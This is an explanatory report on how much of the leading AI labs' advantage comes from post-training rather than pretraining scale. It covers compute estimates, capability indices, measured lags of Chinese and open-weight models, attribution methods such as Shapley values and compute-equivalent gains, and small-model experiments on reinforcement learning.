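# How much of the AI frontier's lead comes from post-training rather than pretraining scale

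## How a language model is built and how the frontier's lead is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies build these models in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to make these predictions from a very large body of text, which takes a great deal of computing power. In the later stages, together called post-training, the company trains it to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools. The frontier consists of the few most capable models at any moment. According to the research group Epoch AI, American companies have built every frontier model since 2023. Chinese companies are some months behind, as are makers of open-weight models, whose weights (the learned numbers inside the model) anyone can download. Part of the frontier's lead comes from larger pretraining runs and the rest from everything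 done after pretraining, but the proportions are disputed.

The distinction between scale and recipe matters because the two spread in different ways. Pretraining scale depends on chips, electricity and buildings, so a rival has to build a data centre to match one. A recipe, meaning the data, ordering, algorithms and settings used to train a model, is knowledge. It can leave with an employee, appear in a paper, or leak through the model's answers when a competitor trains on them (distillation). A lead that comes mostly from scale should last about as long as the hardware advantage behind it, while one that comes mostly from the recipe could shrink quickly. The difference matters to governments. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that put China six to 12 months behind.

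### The stages of training

The Kimi models are a convenient example because Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes them, publishes their weights and technical reports. Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2, its July 2025 model, on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025). A token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, the training program compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual next token, then adjusts the weights to make a better prediction more likely. The resulting base model has learned a great deal of grammar, fact and code, but it may respond to a question with more questions, because questions in web text are often followed by more questions.

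A simple rule gives the approximate cost of this stage in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (weights) active for each token and D is the number of tokens. The 6 counts the operations per parameter for each token: about two to make the prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how each weight should change. Kimi K2 has 1 trillion parameters, but its "mixture of experts" design uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Its total is therefore 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the full trillion parameters in the formula would overestimate this about thirtyfold. Epoch AI estimates about twenty times as much compute for GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but labels that estimate speculative.

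Between pretraining and post-training, many companies add continued pretraining, or mid-training, which is more next-token prediction on data chosen for a purpose. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how Moonshot turned K2 into its successor this way, training it on text and images together. The stage can be very large. Epoch estimates that K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. By the same rule, the compute left after subtracting the original pretraining is enough for about 15 trillion more tokens, which would amount to a second pretraining run.

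Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The model still predicts tokens, but now it trains on example answers to imitate, such as a polite reply, a worked solution, or a record of an agent calling the right tool. SFT uses far less text than pretraining, and good examples are usually scarcer than computing power. For K2, Moonshot built a large pipeline to synthesise examples of agents doing tasks.

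In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Much of the expense comes from producing the attempts and running the environments where they take place. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that Moonshot's RL for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, used 51 million sandboxes (small isolated virtual machines in which the model could run code). Figures for RL in FLOP are rarer. Epoch estimates that training took 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, a model from another Chinese company, and 4.0 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek made from V3's base. The difference, 15% of R1's total, is a rough estimate of the compute used for RL in early 2025.

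That share has probably grown since. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the company's October 2026 model as Kimi K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute", and reports a rise from 55.95% to 61.2% on an internal test of long coding tasks. But according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot believed that developers of open models, who had kept refining RL on bases of about 1 trillion parameters, would eventually reach a limit. Moonshot therefore increased Kimi K3's size to 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active.

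What a finished model can do also depends on two things that don't change its weights. One is the scaffold, or harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory, prompts and repeated attempts. The other is inference compute, the computing power the model uses while answering. Users can often set it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), for example, announced maximum thinking effort as the default, with lower settings to follow. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model wrote 150 million tokens to complete one widely used set of ten evaluations, at $2.11 per task, against a median of 87 million tokens for comparable models. At two operations per active parameter per token, that output took about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of what K2's pretraining took. But the model uses inference compute every time it answers a question, whereas pretraining is done only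 once.

### Where pretraining ends

Companies define the stages of training differently. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains that Moonshot's K3 report contrasts "pre-deployment compute", meaning bigger models and more data, with "post-deployment compute", which includes RL, thinking time and long agent runs. Under that scheme, RL that Moonshot finished before releasing the model still counts as "post-deployment". In the K2.5 report, "pre-training" includes the whole extension of an already trained model. Estimates of the "post-training" share based on such reports could therefore differ widely for the same model.

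In this report, post-training means SFT, preference training (which uses judgements of which of two answers is better) and RL. Continued pretraining counts as pretraining, but appears separately wherever a source allows it. The scaffold and inference compute count as neither. Continued pretraining on worked solutions or records of agents at work serves some of the same purposes as post-training, so any boundary between the two categories leaves some overlap.

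### Benchmark points and the Epoch Capabilities Index

The simplest measure of a lead is the difference between two scores on one benchmark, but the result depends heavily on which benchmark is used. In July 2026 Kimi K3 led a human-preference ranking of front-end web code, with 1,679 points to 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored about 39%, far behind the leaders, as The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported.

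Composite indices average out some of this. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines ten evaluations with fixed weights on a scale from 0 to 100. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October 2026, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, all at 53. The choice of tests and weights strongly influences such results.

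The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) leaves most of the weighting to a statistical model. It draws on more than 45 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Kimi K2*, and borrows its method from item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each AI model gets one unknown capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, s, which measures how sharply scores on it respond to capability. The expected score is then

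1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A fitting procedure looks for the values of C, D and s that best reproduce all the observed scores at once. No model has to take every test, and a hard benchmark counts as hard without anyone having to declare it so. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

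Claude Fable 5.2 set the record at 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous high, GPT-6 Astra's 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Small differences deserve caution. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 169 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, October 2026), and Epoch gives Astra a 72% chance of being the more capable of the two. A deeper limitation is that scoring each model with one number presumes that capability is mostly one thing. Kimi K3 fits that assumption badly, because it ranks first in web design but far back in mathematics.

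### The lag in months

Points mean little to a policymaker, so most discussion uses lag, the time since the frontier was at the follower's current level. In Epoch's earlier count, which covers 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones on the ECI by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

Open-weight models have trailed closed models by an average of four months and 8 ECI points since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch compared the score of the best available open-weight model with the historical record of the frontier. An earlier version of the comparison gave a lag of three months and about 7 points.

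The 8-point gap and the time lag in that result do not match neatly. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and at that pace 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. Part of the mismatch probably arises because the frontier moves in jumps. If the lag is counted from the first model to match or exceed the follower's score, that model may have exceeded it by several points, which makes the lag shorter than the point gap implies.

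Several other estimates of the lead use different trailing models, tests or dates. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) placed Kimi K3 on two indices just after the model was announced. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a cybersecurity-only version of the ECI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time.

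| Follower | Measure | Date (2026) | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's evaluations | May | about 8 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | ECI, preliminary and unofficial | July | 4.4–5.3 months | *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | July | 1.2–1.6 months | *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* |
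| GLM-5.3 | ECI for cybersecurity | October | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 December | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo (US, open-weight) | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 December | 177 days | Raschka |

The Artificial Analysis index and the ECI gave very different lags for Kimi K3 in the same month. K3 scored about 155.5 on the ECI, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2, against 160 for Claude Fable 5. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where K3 is strong, while the ECI estimate included FrontierMath, where it is weak. The ECI figure seems the better guide to general capability, though it rested on a handful of early results. The gap is larger still in cybersecurity. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly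 below the newest frontier models. Still, UK AISI's estimate of the gap for open models had fallen to four to seven months, from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

The measured lag also depends on which date is chosen for the trailing model. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 52 days before Moonshot offered its model to paying users on 23 October. For the same model, the lag is 64 days if counted to 4 November, when the weights came out, and 93 days if counted to 3 December. A lag of a given length also represents a larger capability gap when the frontier is advancing faster. The top Claude score on the ECI rose by 14 points from Claude Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 in November, a year's progress on the earlier trend, so a three-month lag in late 2026 can mean a wider gap than it did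 a year before.

All these figures are backward-looking, and they compare only released or announced models. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its limited launch on 7 April. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimates that model's ECI at 161 and extends the Chinese trend line to project that a Chinese model will reach that level in March 2027. This forward-looking lag of 11 months is about twice the backward-looking one, though it depends on the trend continuing.

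A lag also measures the whole lead, whatever its causes. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspected that size accounted for much of K3's showing. After correcting for its flattering benchmark results, Mowshowitz was not sure that the model did much better in practice than its 2.8 trillion parameters would suggest. Dividing the lead between scale and post-training requires a common unit for the two kinds of progress, such as the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match some other improvement.

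## What it means to give post-training a share of the lead

Measuring pretraining and post-training in a common unit isn't enough to divide the lead between them, because the value of each depends on the other. Davidson, Denain and colleagues noted in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) that larger models often gain more from techniques applied after pretraining. For example, small versions of Toolformer, a language model with access to a calculator and a search engine, struggled to learn to use these tools.

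### When two causes multiply

Suppose one lab has a strong base model and strong post-training, and its rival is weak in both. The invented scores below also cover the two mixed cases, in which a lab is strong in only one.

| | Weak post-training | Strong post-training |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak base** | 20 | 35 |
| **Strong base** | 40 | 80 |

The lead is 60 points. If the rival improves its post-training first, its score goes from 20 to 35, so post-training explains 15 of the 60 points, or 25%. If it improves its base first, post-training then takes it from 40 to 80 and explains 40 points, or 67%. Both calculations use the same four scores. Strong post-training alone adds 15 points and a strong base alone adds 20. The other 25 points appear only when a lab has both, and the data give no basis for assigning them to either one.

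Each order is useful for a different practical question. The 25% is relevant to someone worried about leaks, because a rival that steals the leader's recipe but keeps its own weak base gains 15 points and is still 45 behind. For someone asking how much the leader depends on its recipe, the relevant share is 67%, since the leader would lose 40 points if it had to fall back on its rival's post-training.

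A common compromise is the Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, which averages a cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be added. With two causes there are two orders:

post-training's share = ½ × (15 + 40) = 27.5 points, or 46%

The base gets ½ × (20 + 45) = 32.5 of the 60 points, or 54%, and post-training gets the other 27.5. In effect, the method splits the 25 shared points equally. It has good mathematical properties, but it is a convention, and no action by either lab would change a score by 27.5 points.

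The shares also depend on the scale used to measure capability. In the example, strong post-training multiplies the weak base's score by 1.75, and a strong base doubles the weak lab's score. If the two effects multiplied, the top score would be 70, and shares calculated on logarithms of the scores would be the same in either order. With the actual top score of 80, post-training's logarithmic share is 40% if added first and 50% if added last. That range is much narrower than the 25% to 67% from raw scores, but there is no general reason to think that the logarithm of a benchmark score is the right measure of capability.

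*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) used Shapley values to divide progress in image recognition between algorithms, computing power and data. Algorithms explained 71% of the improvement from AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, to the later ResNeXt-101, but only 25% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to its successor, BiT-L. So the share depends heavily on which two models one compares, even after averaging over the orders in which the factors can be added. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that growth in compute had contributed more than better algorithms did. The study deliberately excluded post-training, so its results can't show how much post-training contributed.

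Outsiders also can't complete this calculation for two real labs, because they can see only two of the four scores. To get the other two, each lab would have to post-train the other's base model. Open weights allow this in one direction, and Cursor's coding model Composer 2, built on Kimi K2.5, is a partial example. But the leading American labs don't release the base models of their flagship models.

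### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) avoids comparing points on one benchmark with points on another. Let S(C) be the score of an ordinary model trained with compute C, and S\*(C) the score of a model trained with the same compute plus some new technique. Davidson and colleagues look for the larger amount of compute, C′, at which the ordinary model would catch up:

S(C′) = S\*(C), and CEG = C′ / C

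Both models should make the best possible use of their compute. If a score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, a technique that adds 7 points has the same effect on the score as multiplying compute by 10^0.7, or about 5. In general, a gain of Δ points is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(Δ/b), where b is the number of points gained per tenfold increase.

One real case involves a verifier, a model that grades another model's solutions to mathematics problems. Training the verifier on human judgements of each step, instead of only on whether the final answer was right, raised the score by about 8 points. A model pretrained with roughly 200 times as much compute scored 20 points higher (72% against 52%), so the technique was equivalent to using about 200^(8/20), or 8, times as much pretraining compute.

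Much of the trouble with CEG comes from dividing by b. Near a benchmark's ceiling, more compute adds few points, so b is small. If b falls from 10 to 2, the same 7-point gain becomes equivalent to 10^3.5, or about 3,200, times the compute. Where the curve is completely flat, no amount of compute matches the gain and the CEG is undefined. An S-shaped curve is a better fit than a straight line, but near the top a small error in the score still becomes a large error in compute. Davidson and colleagues' straight-line fit for Minerva, Google's mathematics model built from PaLM, gave a CEG of 1.2 million on one benchmark, and they thought some of these estimates implausibly high. A very large CEG may mainly show that scaling is a poor way to improve that score.

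The figure also differs by task. Toolformer beat GPT-3, which was trained with about 20 times as much compute, on tests of facts and arithmetic, but its tools hardly helped with translation. Some techniques also let a model do things that no ordinary model could do at any size, such as taking actions on a website, and a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) has no meaning for those abilities.

The gain may also change as models grow. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls an algorithm scale-independent if its CEG is the same at every amount of training compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, by comparing it with the older LSTM. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of prediction error and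 29 times as efficient at a lower, more demanding level. The researchers therefore define a CEG function, f(C), where the new algorithm needs only C/f(C) compute to match the old one trained with compute C. A single multiplier is the value of that function at one point, so it may be misleading for a model a thousand times larger.

The combined gain from several techniques may be much smaller than the product of their separate gains. Davidson and colleagues suspected this but had too little data to check. Gundlach and colleagues tested it on small models, for pretraining techniques only. They reverted four modern components of a transformer one at a time, and multiplying the separate losses predicted a combined gain of 3.55x. When they reverted all four at once, the measured gain was 1.33x. Including the move from LSTMs to transformers, the product was 21.7x and the measured gain was 7.9x.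 They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than in the original because the other parts no longer fit it. Post-training techniques could well behave the same way, since developers also tune them to work together.

### The 2023 survey of post-training techniques

Davidson and colleagues studied how much developers could improve a model without paying for another large training run. They sorted the techniques into five types: better prompts, scaffolds, better fine-tuning data, ways of choosing between several candidate answers, and teaching a model to use tools. Their term "post-training enhancements" is much broader than post-training because it includes prompts, scaffolds and repeated attempts. The table gives seven of their estimates.

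| Technique | What it changes | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as share of training compute | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: fine-tuning to use five tools | Post-training | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | Same |
| InstructGPT: human demonstrations, then RL on human preferences | Post-training | Over 3,900 on following instructions; over 130 on some language tests; none on many | 0.3% | Same |
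| Orca: imitating a larger model's explanations | Post-training (distillation) | About 10 | 2.5% | Same |
| Minerva: more training on carefully cleaned scientific text | Continued pretraining | About 5 on two easier benchmarks; over 67 on two harder ones | 10% | Same |
| Chain of thought: prompting the model to reason step by step | Prompt and inference compute | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
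| LATS: an agent that searches through possible actions | Scaffold and inference compute | Over 10 on a coding test | None | 80 times |
| Verification: writing 100 solutions and choosing the best-rated | Inference compute and a trained verifier | Over 26 on school maths | 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the gains they could estimate were above 5, and many were above 20. The one-time compute needed to apply a technique was typically below 1% of the original training compute and sometimes below 0.01%. The compute needed for each answer varied far more, from no increase to a factor of 100 or more. Techniques with larger gains tended to need more compute, either up front or per answer.

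Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running their own experiments. They looked for pairs in which a small model with a given technique beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller's is a lower bound on the gain, which is why many of the figures begin with "over". Where a paper offered several such pairs on a benchmark, they usually kept the highest ratio. That is reasonable if the gain is the same at every scale, but otherwise it favours the scale at which the technique helps most.

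The published results have biases too. Researchers choose benchmarks on which their technique does well, and are more likely to report a comparison with a larger model if the result favors their technique. Many of the larger models were also trained inefficiently. The chain-of-thought estimate relied on PaLM, and the largest version of PaLM was trained on too little text for its size, which made the technique look better by comparison. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with models from Anthropic, the gain on seven benchmarks fell to between 1.2 and 2. On an eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, and the formula gave a meaningless 0.05.

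Despite these problems, the survey is good evidence that changes made with little compute after pretraining can improve performance on particular tasks as much as several times the training compute would. Its individual numbers are much less reliable. They also measure each technique's gain over a model that lacks it, usually from the GPT-3 era, rather than the advantage of one well-trained modern model over another.

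### Forecasts and newer estimates

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate a trend from the survey. They were working on risk assessment for SaferAI and wanted to know how much more capable an open or stolen model might become as people found better ways to use it. They added more techniques, used their judgement to adjust each CEG to an imagined "average task", and calculated a running total for each of the five types.

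To combine the types, they ranked the totals from highest to lowest and discounted each more heavily than the last:

total CEG = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

M is a "composability" constant that nobody had measured, and they set it to 0.6. Their latest totals, from 2023, were 169 for data, 161 for choosing between answers, 45 for prompts, 44 for scaffolds and 16 for tools. Multiplying these totals would give about 860 million. The result of their formula depends mostly on M. It gives about 45,000 when M is 0.6, about 1,200 when M is 0.3 and about 2.4 million when M is 0.8.

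The resulting trend was a tenfold gain per year, or about fourfold to fortyfold across the values of M that Lifland and colleagues thought defensible. They asked readers not to take the number too seriously, listed "serious flaws" in CEG itself, and recommended that future work mostly track raw performance instead. They also noted that the base model limits what enhancements can achieve, since it would be practically impossible to find ones that made GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming.

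Reasoning models have since made the 2023 figures out of date. These models learn through RL to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that the early ones gained about as much as they would have from 10 times the pretraining compute, with a plausible range of 1 to 100 times. Epoch fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of earlier OpenAI models, then calculated how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart, o1. On a test of graduate-level science, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much, although reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the compute. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch examined showed essentially no improvement.

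Part of that gain comes from thinking time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could run with or without extended thinking, so Epoch could separate the effect of training from that of thinking time, assuming the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. The two contributed about equally, so a tenfold gain would be roughly threefold from each, multiplied together. But this split measures the effect of thinking time on a model already trained to use it. The same number of thinking tokens might have helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet much less.

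Estimates of yearly progress have also risen, but they don't isolate post-training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) draws a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. It finds that, with post-training included, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. Ho and colleagues found a factor of about 3 a year for pretraining in earlier years. The difference can't simply be credited to post-training, because the two estimates cover different periods and measure capability differently. Distillation also inflates the newer figure, since the compute counted for a small model usually excludes the compute used for its larger teacher.

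Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that all training improvements together contribute a factor of about 10 per year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. For post-training alone, the main yearly estimate it found was an informal factor of 3 from Anthropic, published without any reasoning. There is too little public data on post-training compute to work out a reliable trend.

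### Compute spent, capability gained and the difference between labs

Post-training's share can mean its share of the compute, of a model's capability, or of one lab's lead over another. These shares can be very different.

The share of compute is the easiest to state. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* puts pretraining at 90–99% of total training compute when officials drafted the EU AI Act. The proportion has since shifted towards post-training, which matters for laws that use training compute as a proxy for capability. The share also depends on what one counts. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that training compute normally means the final run and leaves out experiments. A good recipe may take many experiments to find, so counting only the final run can greatly understate the compute used to find it.

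Post-training can account for much of a model's capability while using little of its compute. InstructGPT's post-training took about 0.3% as much compute as its pretraining, yet the 1.3-billion-parameter version beat the original GPT-3, which was more than 130 times larger, on three language benchmarks.

Training models to follow instructions improves them a great deal, but every leading lab now does it, so it doesn't by itself explain one lab's lead over another. Reasoning training gave OpenAI an advantage when only o1 had it. DeepSeek came close within months, and after that reasoning training could contribute to a gap only through differences in how well each lab did it. A CEG of 10 over a model with no reasoning training doesn't measure those differences.

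Shares can also stop making sense when base models favor one lab and post-training favors the other. In the invented example, a lab with a strong base and weak post-training scores 40, and a lab with a weak base and strong post-training scores 35. Under the Shapley method, the base contributes 32.5 points to the first lab's 5-point lead and post-training contributes minus 27.5, or 650% and minus 550%. Similar cases may be common near the frontier, where the gaps are small and change sign from one task to another. In September 2026, for instance, GPT-6 Astra led on the ECI and on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

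A technique that everyone uses can still widen a lead that comes from scale. In the example, the stronger base model leads by 20 points when both labs have weak post-training and by 45 when both have strong post-training, even though neither lab has a better recipe. Gundlach and colleagues similarly conclude that developers with large compute budgets gain more from pretraining algorithms than smaller developers do.

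## Experiments that vary pretraining and reinforcement learning together

To test whether a stronger base model gains more from the same post-training, researchers can pretrain many models to different levels and then run the same RL on each. This would be too expensive at frontier scale, so the available experiments use small models and narrow tasks. But they fill in all four cells of the table, including the two that outsiders can't observe for real labs.

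### A grid of chess models

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) made the experiment affordable by using chess. Its models have the same design as ordinary language models but read and write moves instead of words. Each move is four tokens: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches, and a marker for special cases such as castling. The vocabulary has only 81 tokens, and a program can check every answer exactly.

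Training followed the usual stages of pretraining, SFT and RL. In pretraining, models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, learned to predict the next token in human chess games from the website Lichess. For SFT, the team built worked examples from 33,000 chess puzzles. A pretrained model proposed several dozen ways each game might continue. The team listed these as a reasoning trace, then gave the best continuation, according to the chess engine Stockfish, as the answer. In RL, each model attempted a puzzle eight times, and an attempt earned a reward of 1 only if every move was right.

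The main comparison used four model sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters). The team ran RL from several points in each model's pretraining, which gave 36 combinations. They measured pass@1, the share of puzzles a model solves in a single attempt, and pass@16, the share it solves at least once in 16 attempts.

RL raised pass@1 substantially in every run. With a small compute budget, almost all of it should go to pretraining, because a weak model rarely solves a puzzle and so rarely gets a reward to learn from. As the budget grew, further pretraining helped less and the best share for RL increased, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. A curve fitted to all the runs gave a similar trend across model sizes, with RL's best share rising from about 20% for the 50-million-parameter model to 28% for the 680-million one. Shifting some compute between the two stages from these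 splits changes the predicted score very little.

Pass@16, by contrast, rose during RL for the smallest model, but for the larger ones it stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. Spending the same compute on more pretraining often raised it more than RL did.

### How pretraining changes the return on RL

Shen and colleagues summarised the pass@1 results in one formula:

score after RL = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

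L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts moves in games it has not seen. N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C is the compute spent on RL. C₀ is fixed at 10²⁰ FLOP. The first term, f(L), is therefore the score after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, and g(N, T) is the number of points that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds.

Pretraining affects both terms of the formula. Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and the two rankings nearly matched (a rank correlation of 0.99 at the reference amount). Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster during RL. A tenfold increase in pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and a tenfold increase in parameters added 0.4 to 1.4 points. The team got these ranges by refitting the formula with one model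 size left out at a time.

The published curves give a rough two-by-two table for puzzles of medium difficulty. The two loss values below are chosen for illustration.

| | SFT only | SFT and 10²⁰ FLOP of RL |
|---|---|---|
| **Weaker base (loss 0.55)** | 6.3% | 14.2% |
| **Stronger base (loss 0.50)** | 10.4% | 24.2% |

The best and worst cells differ by 17.9 points. RL accounts for 7.9 of them (44%) if added to the weaker base and 13.8 (77%) if added to the stronger one, so its share depends on whether pretraining or RL is counted first, at least in chess. RL raises the score about 2.3-fold in both rows, so on a logarithmic scale its share is about 60% in either order. The percentages would change with other loss values or RL budgets, and the curve for the SFT-only column fits the data only moderately well.

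Pretraining also seems to limit what RL can reach. The 20-million-parameter models were small enough to train with RL until their scores levelled off. Among ten of them that differed only in how long they had pretrained, the estimated ceiling ranged from 12% to 47%. Models with lower pretraining loss had higher ceilings.

Shen and colleagues then tested whether the pattern holds for text. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on up to 200 billion tokens, most of them mathematical web text, and saved 14 versions along the way. They trained each version with SFT on worked solutions, then with RL on about 25,000 mathematics problems. Again, lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after RL, and more pretraining tokens went with faster improvement. The pattern is therefore less likely to be peculiar to chess. But they used only one model size, so they couldn't confirm the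 part of the formula that concerns parameters.

### Whether RL adds abilities

The flat pass@16 scores bear on a dispute over whether RL can produce abilities the base model lacked or only makes a model more reliable at things the base model could already do occasionally. If RL only improves reliability, the base model limits what post-training can achieve, and a lab with a weak base model can't make up the difference with better RL.

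A small example shows how the two scores can move in opposite directions. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose that a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After RL it solves A 80% of the time and B never. The average scores are:

| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
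|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6% | 42% | 93% |
| After RL | 40% | 50% | 50% |

The RL-trained model looks far better with one attempt. But with a hundred attempts, the base model nearly always solves both problems, while the RL-trained model still solves only one.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems with images, drawing up to hundreds of answers per problem. The RL-trained models solved more problems when k, the number of answers drawn, was small, but the base models solved more as k grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its RL-trained version at k = 128. In a separate run, pass@1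 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% as RL continued, while pass@256 fell.

A model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Of 25 such problems that the base model answered correctly, 24 had at least one sound solution. Results were similar for programming problems, which are hard to pass by guessing. Their evidence that the base model could already produce the same reasoning as the RL-trained model is weaker, because they measured the probability the base model assigned to the RL-trained model's solutions on only two competition problems.

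Even if this account is entirely right, RL can produce much of a lead. Most benchmarks and users depend on the first answer, and a correct answer among 128 is useful only to someone who can pick it out. Reliability matters even more in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of completing 20 steps without an error, but at 99% the chance is 82%. A model that only became more reliable at familiar steps could therefore finish tasks it almost never finished before.

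Shen and colleagues could examine the change more closely in chess because they could see the probability of every legal move. In one 50-million-parameter model, RL on easy puzzles mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. It also reinforced wrong moves, which helps explain why pass@16 hardly rose. A uniform exaggeration of the model's existing preferences, represented by applying one exponent to all the probabilities, explained only a little over half of the variation. But a move with a 3% probability was already available to the model before RL, so the result doesn't settle whether RL can create something wholly new.

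### Combining skills

Tasks that require a model to combine skills provide stronger evidence that RL can teach new abilities. Lifan Yuan and colleagues gave models two functions, f and g, but withheld the combination f(g(x)). The models learned to combine the functions through RL and could apply this skill in new settings.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a number puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The paper represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations and tracked which tree shapes the model learned. After RL, the model solved puzzles with more numbers than it had trained on and used tree shapes it had not seen in training. It learned shallow, balanced trees first and remained poor at some lopsided ones. Pass@k alone would not have revealed this, because it counts correct answers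 regardless of their structure.

Practice on combined problems also seems to carry over to longer combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) chained pairs of problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first, then tested models on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69% after RL with the pairs, compared with 40% after RL on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78% and 58%.

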